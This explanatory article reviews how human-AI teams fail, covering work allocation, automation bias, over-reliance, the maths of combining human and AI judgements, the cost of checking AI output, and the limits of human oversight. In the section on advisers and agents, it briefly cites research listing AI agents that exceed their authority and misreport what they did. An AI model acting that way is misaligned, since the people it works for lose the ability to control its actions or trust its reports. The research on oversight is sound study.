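# How human-AI teams fail in dividing work, interaction, feedback and organisational adoption

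## What a human-AI team is and the four stages at which it can fail

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, each affecting the result. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of a detection program is part of one, as is a programmer who asks a coding tool to fix a bug and then checks the fix. Employers set up such teams hoping that people and software will make up for each other's weaknesses. Sometimes they do, but often the team does worse than one of its members would have done alone.

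Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the insurer handles claims in Australia for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. A customer files the claim online, usually for no more than 500 Australian dollars, and seven AI programs process it. Their tasks include checking the policy, comparing the claim with weather records, looking for signs of fraud and working out a payout. The last program writes a summary, and a claims handler reads it and makes the payment decision.

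Four things have to go right in that office. Someone has to decide how to divide the work between the software and the handler (task allocation). The handler has to read the summary and judge when to believe it (interaction). Someone has to find out later which decisions were wrong and tell the people who can do something about it (feedback). Over years of use, the company has to train staff, settle who answers for mistakes and keep people able to assess a claim by hand (adoption). Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* touches on most of this. According to the company, potential rejections go to experienced handlers, staff learn to challenge the AI's recommendations, and dashboards compare its output with actual claim outcomes. The company also reports that small claims now take less than one day instead of about seven, but it gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the team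 decides better than the handler or the software would alone.

### How each stage goes wrong

Ahmed, Anni and Rony set out these four stages in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) after reviewing research from healthcare, journalism, education, management and defence.

On their account, allocation goes wrong mainly because people misjudge their own limits. Dividing work well requires metaknowledge, or knowing which cases one can judge correctly. A handler without it misjudges which claims to keep and which to pass on. Vague roles also cause problems. If nobody has settled who is responsible for the decision, or if the handler's job has shrunk to clicking a button, the handler becomes less attentive before any particular claim goes wrong.

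During interaction, the problem is how much work it takes to check the AI's output. Opaque output takes effort to interpret, and long explanations add to the reading. Overloaded people then tend to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. Fluent, confident text makes this worse because it makes a wrong conclusion look finished. When several AI programs work in sequence, one program's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the person at the end has trouble finding where the mistake started.

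Feedback is supposed to keep a person's trust in line with the system's reliability. When the system doesn't show how uncertain its outputs are, some users accept everything and others abandon it after a single visible mistake. Telling users the right answer after a decision, known as outcome feedback, can correct both habits. Too many warnings reinforce both habits because people stop reading the warnings.

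Ahmed and colleagues use "adoption" to mean the long process of absorbing AI into an organisation's routines, not the decision to buy it. The failures they place at this stage include deskilling (losing the ability to do the task without the AI), unclear responsibility for errors, and the strain of keeping up with tools that may threaten one's job.

Cutting across the stages are six clusters of risk:

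- trust miscalibration, or relying on the system more or less than it deserves
- cognitive burden
- an accountability gap, where nobody clearly answers for a mistake
- capability erosion, which includes deskilling
- goal misalignment, as when software optimises for speed in a profession that cares more about fairness
- AI anxiety and technostress

The scheme's bolder claim is that failures cascade, with a mistake at one stage causing others later. In the claims office, for example, the company might give the handler a pure approval role. With hundreds of summaries to get through, the handler would start to skim and agree with nearly everything. That would leave few disagreements for anyone to learn from, and after two years there could be no one in the office able to assess a claim unaided. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a loop in which exhausted staff cope by delegating more to the AI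 and so become more dependent on it. Repairs can also backfire. An explanation added for transparency is one more thing to read, and may push a tired reader towards the shortcut it was meant to prevent.

This cascade is plausible, but almost none of it has been tested directly. Ahmed and colleagues call their framework theoretical and say the strength and direction of its links "remain largely untested". They draw on separate studies, mostly from well-funded Western institutions, and evidence that each risk exists does not show that one produces the next. To show that, someone would have to change the allocation of work in some teams and not others, then follow both groups through the later stages. Until then, the cascade remains a hypothesis, though the four stages are a useful way to sort failures.

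Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide the process differently in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 empirical papers. They borrow four phases from research on human teams: team formation, task and role development, team development, and team improvement. These phases follow the team more than the organisation around it. They found that researchers had concentrated on the two middle phases, which cover assigning roles, delegating and building a shared understanding of the work, and had neglected how teams form and how they improve over the long run. Ahmed and colleagues make a similar complaint, that short laboratory studies reveal little about risks that take months or years to appear.

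### One hundred decisions

Whether a team has failed depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a claims handler and an AI adviser assess 100 claims, each with a yes-or-no answer. Alone, the handler gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. In the team, the AI recommends an answer and the handler decides. The handler accepts 72 of the AI's 80 right answers and rejects 3 of its 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, since there are only two options, so the team gets 72 + 3 = 75 right. That is better than the handler alone but worse than the AI alone.

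| | AI right (80 claims) | AI wrong (20 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Handler accepts | 72: team right | 17: team wrong (over-reliance) |
| Handler rejects | 8: team wrong (under-reliance) | 3: team right |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for judging such a result. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, as this team does, 75 to 70. Synergy means that the team does better than either the person or the software alone. This team does worse than the software, 75 to 80, so the office would have made fewer mistakes by letting the software decide.

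The team's score is the AI's score, minus the right answers the handler rejects, plus the wrong answers the handler rejects, which here is 80 − 8 + 3 = 75. The team beats the AI only if the handler rejects more wrong answers than right ones. This handler rejected 8 right answers, so synergy would have required rejecting at least 9 of the 20 wrong ones.

In real experiments, some teams have beaten their better member and others have not. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research group that used the same experimental design on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, the same pattern as in the worked case. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI, but the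 experiment did not test this. The hotel pattern is more typical. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the average team beat the person alone by about half a standard deviation and fell short of its better member by about a third of a standard deviation.

Synergy is not always the right standard. If law or company policy requires a person to decide, as Allianz's policy does for spoiled-food claims, the software cannot be used alone, so augmentation is the standard that matters. An employer may also accept a slightly lower average score from a team whose human member catches rare and very expensive errors.

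*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the two kinds of mistake in the table as over-reliance, which is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting advice that is right. An experimenter can count both behaviours. Trust is an attitude and may not match behaviour, since a handler may distrust a system and still have to follow it.

Less over-reliance does not always make a better team, either. A handler who accepted every recommendation would over-rely on all 20 wrong answers and still score 80, five more than the team in the table. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because the handler is only complying and cannot tell good advice from bad.

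The same behaviour can produce very different over-reliance figures, depending on the definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice and over-reliance means only dropping a right first answer for wrong advice. Suppose the handler had started out right on 11 of the 20 claims that the AI got wrong, and gave way on 8 of them. The strict count of over-reliance is 8. The looser count is 17, because it includes the other 9 claims, on which the handler had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

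### Advisers and agents

In the worked case, the person always makes the final decision, as in most of the research. People did so in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies by how the team worked. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI recommends and one person decides.

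Some researchers would not call that a team. One definition that Hughes and Habli quote requires roles that adapt as the work goes on, mutual communication and a shared picture of the situation, and a program that prints "pay" or "refuse" offers little of this. Hughes and Habli object that such definitions are too abstract to separate a teammate from a tool, and they doubt that findings carry over from one type of team to another. Their doubt seems fair when the same label covers house-price estimates and video-game football. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that calling an AI a teammate does not establish that the human and the AI perform well together. The broad definition used at the start has the advantage of leaving that question open.

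An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending a payment, rather than only giving answers. Working with one involves delegation, which means handing a task or a single case to the other partner to complete. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the choice of which adviser to consult from the decision to authorise it to act, partly because delegation can shift accountability.

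AI systems can be placed on a scale from pure adviser to fully independent agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides this scale by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates different levels with the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over at any moment. A consultant comments while the agent plans and does the work, and may have no direct way to take control. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice, separate from how capable the system is.

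Two Allianz systems show how much depends on that choice. The Australian one consists of AI agents, but they only advise on payment, and a claims handler approves it. In German pet insurance, Allianz reports that software processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025 and passed the cases it was uncertain about to people. The person can also be subordinate to the AI. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found AI acting as an assistant in healthcare, an arbiter in finance and a manager in management, where one worker described someone coming by once a week to check that staff were following the system.

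Over-reliance takes a different form with an agent, because the person has to judge a finished piece of work rather than accept or reject a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

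An agent can also fail someone while getting the answer right. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that a person who delegates a task also hands over discretion about how to do it. Their list of 23 kinds of delegation failure includes agents that exceed their authority and agents that misreport what they did. A score like 75 out of 100 would not reflect many of these failures. They are a reason to be cautious about applying results about advisers to agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that most earlier work on trust and reliance kept the human as decision maker, on tasks the researchers had picked.

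### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can show that certain teams cannot outperform their better member, regardless of training or interface. Such a proof applies only when its assumptions hold, and we cannot tell from the proof whether a real claims office meets them.

Laboratory experiments can measure the person, the AI and the team on the same cases, as a test of synergy requires, and random assignment lets them separate cause from coincidence. But most omit the AI-alone condition, and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* came with one. Vaccaro and colleagues add that their pooled results do not establish effects on learning, lasting skill or an organisation's performance, and that experiments vary too much for the average to predict the result of any particular application. Laboratory experiments are therefore much more useful for studying allocation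 and interaction than adoption.

Field trials put the AI into a working clinic or office and measure real output. They seldom let it work alone, because someone would bear the consequences of its mistakes, so they mostly provide evidence about augmentation at one site with one version of the software. Operating records cover far more cases but usually lack a comparison group. They also can't be used to tell a wrong payment from a right one if software closes a claim and nobody disputes it.

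Surveys can reveal what workers fear or quietly work around, which accuracy scores don't measure. But they are poor evidence of how well people supervise an AI, as the confident programmers above show. Posts by users are also skewed, because people tend to write about what is unusual or infuriating. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described a delegation failure. That was enough to map the range of failures, but they warn against inferring a failure rate from these counts because of this skew.

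Case reports of accidents are the most natural place to look for a cascade, because investigators can trace a single failure from the way an organisation divided the work to the harm that followed. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so they leave out organisations that divided the work just as badly and came to no harm.

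## Mathematical limits on combining human and machine decisions

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that any fixed rule for combining a human's and an AI's probability estimates into one decision will in some settings do worse than the less accurate partner working alone, unless the rule nearly always follows the same partner. Suppose a claims handler and an AI adviser each estimate the probability that a claim is valid. The result applies whether the office follows whichever of them is more confident or averages the two estimates and pays if the average is above one half.

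### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and assumes that both partners are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a partner gives a 60% chance, 60% turn out positive. Most people are less well calibrated than this. Alone, each partner answers "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that returns a yes or a no based only on the partners' probabilities.

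Peng and colleagues call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate partner in every possible setting. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy, which most of this literature calls "complementarity". A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives one particular partner's answer, except for ties at exactly 50% and cases where another partner is certain. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

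Here is how a sensible rule can fail on 100 claims, where "positive" means valid:

| Claims | Person's probability | Machine's probability | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 |

The person gives 50 claims a 0.6 probability of being valid, and 30 of them are. The person gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them are valid, so the person is calibrated. By accepting the first group and rejecting the second, the person working alone gets 30 + 40 = 70 claims right. The machine's figures are identical.

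If the team follows the more confident partner, it answers "no" whenever the two disagree, because 0.2 is further from one half than 0.6 is. It is wrong all 20 times and gets 20 + 40 = 60 right, ten fewer than either partner alone. Averaging gives 0.4 on the same 20 claims, so the team again answers "no" and is wrong. An office that had kept records would have noticed that disputed claims always turn out valid, and could get 80 right by answering "yes" whenever the partners disagreed.

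That learned rule isn't safe everywhere either. Suppose another office has the same probabilities in its table, but 30 of the valid claims fall in the first row, 10 in the second and none among the disputed 20. Both partners are still calibrated and 70% accurate, but "yes when they disagree" now gets 60 claims right, while following the more confident partner gets 80. The probabilities are identical in the two offices, so the records are needed to tell them apart.

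The proof builds a trap of this kind for any rule. Take a rule that answers "no" when the person says 0.6 and the machine 0.2. The recipe in the proof then gives a batch of 17 cases:

- Three are positive. The partners give them 0.6 and 0.2, so the rule gets all three wrong.
- Two are negative, and the person can't tell them from the first three. The person says 0.6 to all five, which is calibrated because three of the five are positive.
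- Twelve are negative, and the machine can't tell them from the first three. It gives 0.2 to all 15, which is also calibrated.

Each partner recognises the other's confusing cases with certainty, so the person gets 15 of the 17 cases right and the machine 14, while the rule gets at most 14. On this batch the rule is worse than the person but may match the machine. A rule that isn't tied to the machine must also contradict the machine somewhere, and that disagreement supplies a second batch, which for the two rules above is the mirror image of the first. Across both batches, each partner gets 29 of 34 right and the rule gets at most 28. The only rules that avoid this result are those that never contradict one of the partners, and such a rule just follows that partner.

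The exception is certainty, because a calibrated partner who says 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the other partner thinks. An office can therefore safely follow one partner by default and let the other overrule it only when certain, for instance when the handler sees that the software has looked up the weather for the wrong town. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the 5% of mistakes might all fall in the cases where the partners disagree.

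This worst-case result doesn't establish how common the bad settings are, and averaging might work well for years in some offices. The result also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaging never does worse than the worse partner. In the table above, averaging slightly improves that score, from 0.200 to 0.192, while accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when a question has more than two possible answers.

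### Errors that differ

Peng and colleagues found that the successful methods they examined for combining predictions relied on either independent errors or data on how the partners' errors are related.

The classic result on combining independent judgments is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI system will make unrelated errors, since both may read the same file and be misled by the same detail.

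Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out how much shared errors matter to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity with some error. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. But suppose the person knows only that their covariance with the truth is at least δ. Then a cautious rule is sure to improve on the person alone only if

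γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error),

where γ is the largest covariance that the two sets of errors might have. Errors that are unrelated, or that tend to go in opposite directions, always pass this test. When the errors go the same way, the AI has to be better or the person worse for the guarantee to hold. Byun and Wilder read this as a movement towards automation. Their standard is augmentation, so synergy would be harder still.

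They then found that people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as entirely separate from their own, even when the two overlap. A small overlap does no harm, but a large one can make the person less accurate than they would be without the AI.

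A weak partner can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of its teammates. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a scheme in which one person and a machine decide separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. In its simulations, this scheme could beat a majority vote of three people, even with a machine less accurate than they were, when people tended to share mistakes with each other but not with the machine.

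### Regions of advantage

If errors aren't independent, the office needs to know which cases the person handles better and which the algorithm does. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) split the cases into regions, within which the person and the algorithm each have a constant average error. The team's error in each region is an average of these two errors, weighted by how much the person relies on their own judgement there.

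If the algorithm is at least as good as the person in every region, no weighting can beat the algorithm, and the same is true with the roles reversed. A team that uses the same weight in every region can't achieve synergy either, so a handler who always "half trusts" the software will never beat the better of the two working alone.

These results depend on the assumption that the team's error in a region lies between its members' errors. The model therefore excludes cases where two forecasts miss in opposite directions and their average is more accurate than either.

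Donahue and colleagues illustrate the possible cases with an example in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and the doctors rely more on their own judgement for type 2, where they are more accurate than the algorithm.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
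|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild differences, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Mild differences, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Strong differences, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Strong differences, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

With mild differences, the team's average error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's 0.5. With strong differences, the team's error is 0.45, so it achieves synergy even though the averages and weights haven't changed.

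The general condition, when the algorithm is better on average, is

(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < Cov(weight on the person, D).

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm. For each region, D is how far the algorithm's error is above its own average, minus the same figure for the person. The condition means that the person has to take over where the algorithm is unusually weak, and do so strongly enough to make up for being worse overall. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both cases, while the right side is 0.1 with mild differences and 0.175 with strong ones.

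The person and the algorithm may both perform worse in the same region and still achieve synergy, provided the gap in their performance varies enough across regions. This is consistent with Byun and Wilder's result because the weights in the table are already matched to the regions, while the decision maker in their result doesn't know which weights suit each region.

Synergy reduces fairness because it requires some cases where the person is better than the algorithm, and any reliance on the algorithm in those cases makes decisions worse. In the strong case, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. If the types happen to line up with race or age, the improvement for one group comes with more errors for the other.

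### Learning to defer

Donahue and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows where the regions are. Learning to defer is a way of finding them from data. In Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person. Training chooses the model's answers and its decisions to pass so as to minimise

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ × ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ)].

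For case i, yᵢ is the right answer, mᵢ is the model's prediction and hᵢ is the person's. The function ℓ gives the penalty for a bad prediction, and sᵢ is 1 if the model passes the case to the person and 0 otherwise. The person's behaviour is fixed, so the model has to adapt to it. A designer can also add a penalty for each case passed, to save the person's time.

An older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's penalty with a constant, as if the person were equally good at everything. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer program that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor. But if the program is wrong on 40% of them and the doctor on 50%, the program should still diagnose them, despite its uncertainty.

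Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients. In one test they flipped 30% of the decision maker's answers for one group, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system passed fewer cases from that group to the decision maker, and the best versions outperformed both the model and the decision maker. However, the "people" in these experiments were neural networks with some extra information, so the tests show that the mathematics works, but not how a real judge or doctor would work with the system.

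The first practical obstacle is data, because the objective needs cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) argue that standard methods need many labels from every expert and burdensome retraining when the experts change. Their alternative needs no training and cut the number of labels per expert by up to 91.3%. In tests with simulated experts, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) got most of the benefit from 50 labels per expert, as long as those labels were good.

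*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models another problem, which arises once an office is using such a system. When the office accepts the machine's answer without review, nobody finds out whether it was right. New evidence comes only from the cases sent to reviewers, who can handle a limited number.

More data won't always help a human-AI team. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ideal rule, which is to pass a case to the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. The router, which decides who answers, has to estimate the person's chance of being right accurately enough to make that comparison correctly. The more specialised the person's expertise, the more detailed the router's information has to be, and at some point it is so detailed that the person may be unnecessary.

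If the person knows things the router can't observe, the ideal rule generally can't be achieved. For example, a handler might learn something decisive by phoning a customer, but the router has to assign the case before the call. Letting the handler choose instead doesn't easily solve the problem, since people are often poor judges of which cases they can handle.

Evidence suggests that combining human and AI decisions could improve accuracy, but that the gain is hard to achieve. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) collected 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of them, and committees of people were right on a further 12.7% that the AI got wrong. A router that always chose correctly between the AI and the committee would therefore have scored 78.0%, but none of the methods tested delivered this gain consistently across tasks.

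Routing is difficult partly because an AI's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that in some of its datasets, the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong.

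### The cost of checking

So far the person's time has mostly been free. When someone hands a whole task to an AI, checking the result can take up much of the time saved. The simplest calculation is

expected time = handing over + checking + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand).

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Handing it to an AI takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 20, and 30% of results are so bad that the person has to start again by hand. The expected time is then 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, which saves 17. If checking takes 30 minutes and half the results fail, the expected time is 5 + 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes, 5 more than doing the task by hand. On average, delegation saves time only if fewer than 58% of results fail when checking takes 20 minutes, or fewer than 42% when it takes 30.

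*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to OpenAI's models on 220 professional tasks. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred 39% of them to the expert's own work. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work is only 1.12 times faster than without the model. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

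These figures understate the models' usefulness, since many of the losing drafts were still usable. They are also from 2025, and newer models fail less often. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a perfect and instant model could make this work only about 3.7 times faster.

The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose that in the 43-minute case the checker catches only 80% of them. The average time per task falls to 5 + 20 + 0.24 × 60 = 39.4 minutes because the person redoes fewer tasks, so a less careful checker looks more productive if only time is recorded. However, 6% of tasks are delivered with errors. If the person working alone would have made no mistakes, delegation saves 20.6 minutes per task but adds 0.06 errors, so it saves time overall only if correcting an error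 later takes less than about 343 minutes (20.6 / 0.06). Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Lijo models how long a person should spend checking an AI's work by treating checking as a search. The chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a caught error takes 10 minutes to fix and a missed one wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who knows how reliable the AI is should check just long enough that 0.85% of results still go out wrong. A more reliable AI therefore saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%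 and checking is no longer worthwhile.

A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will check too little. With the same numbers, and an AI that is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, this worker saves about 12 minutes while doing each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, although the true figure was 30%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it is only weak evidence about how they would behave.

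People may also check the AI's work too little, even if they misjudge nothing, when someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against the reward for a correct result. In the main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and getting a correct result instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

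Handing the task over unchecked therefore lowers the worker's expected results by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will hand it over whenever doing the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units and gets back at most 1.5 from the effort saved. Because the worker's best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, a slight improvement in the AI can make someone switch from doing all the work to doing none.

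Some work is also much easier to check than other work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that software can check computer code that comes with a formal proof, while open-ended research needs laborious human review. They suggest that the cost of monitoring an AI may make a human the cheaper choice for high-stakes tasks.

### People who react to the machine

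Nearly all of these models describe the person by fixed numbers, such as an accuracy or a time to find an error, but people change when they work with a machine. In the first table, the handler gave a probability without seeing the machine's. If the handler saw the machine's first and repeated it, the 20 disagreements that the learned rule resolves would disappear, and the team would drop from 80 right answers to 70. The models also leave out handlers who lose their skills over the years, or who improve because someone tells them the right answers afterwards.

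The theorem assumes that wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, which few insurers or customers would accept. Much of this mathematics also concerns single answers. When an agent has edited forty files, there may be no human version to compare them with, and so no disagreements to learn from.

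## Why human supervisors miss machine errors, and the rules that depend on them

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued since the 1980s that handing work to a machine can make people worse at supervising it. Yet many laws rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

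Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and has to step in when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

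The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the attention problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

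If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The systems that work best may need the most spending on operator training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene.

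This is an argument supported by scattered studies, and some of it applies poorly to office work. A plant can go out of control in seconds, whereas a claims handler can usually put a doubtful file aside. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The points about practice and attention apply better to office work, as does a 1980 result Bainbridge cites, in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

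Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes the job itself, because people adapt their skills and routines to it. They criticise the usual way of dividing work between people and machines, which is to list what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA) and give each task to whichever does it better. These lists assume that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged.

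In the claims office, for example, a program might summarise each file so that the handler no longer has to read it. A handler who read the whole file might also have noticed that the kitchen in the photographs was not the claimant's. The software was not given this check because nobody had listed it as a task.

### Out of the loop

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Someone who loses it while a machine does the work is "out of the loop". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US researchers, gives several reasons for this: people are poor at monitoring, they may trust the system too much, the system may show little of what it is doing, and people become less engaged when they have less to do. Employers also often automate a task so that staff can do something else, which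 draws their attention away from the system.

The committee quotes researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which is that the more extensive and reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. Overseers benefit from clearer displays only when they are looking at them.

A 2014 meta-analysis that the National Academies cite tested part of this theory. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it worked more independently, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.

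When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. The correlation was −0.34 across nine experiments in which the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, so more automation was associated with worse performance. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees have farther to fall.

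The effect was stronger, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also help to choose an action. This suggests that a program that sets out the facts of a claim leaves the handler better prepared to take over than one that recommends a payment. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and rank correlations show how consistently performance falls but not how far.

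The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The breakdowns studied were complete, so people had to take over, whereas an AI system that gives one wrong answer among many right ones doesn't force anyone to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

### Rare errors and many approvals

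The National Academies list rare and unexpected events among those people are most likely to miss. Even an attentive person will let some errors through if there are enough cases. Suppose the software in the claims office proposes 1,000 payments a month and gets 10 wrong. The handler has a 90% chance of catching each wrong payment and mistakenly stops 5% of the 990 correct ones.

On average, the handler catches nine of the ten errors. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one wrong payment gets through in roughly two months out of three. The handler also stops about 50 correct payments, so only 9 of the 59 stops, or 15%, catch a real error, and the handler learns that their suspicions are usually wrong.

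Now suppose the software improves until only one payment in 1,000 is wrong. With so little to find, the handler pays less attention and has only a 40% chance of catching an error. Each file takes two minutes to check in both cases.

| | 10 errors in 1,000 | 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching each error | 90% | 40% |
| Errors caught per month | 9 | 0.4 |
| Errors missed per month | 1 | 0.6 |
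| Hours of checking per error caught | 3.7 | 83 |

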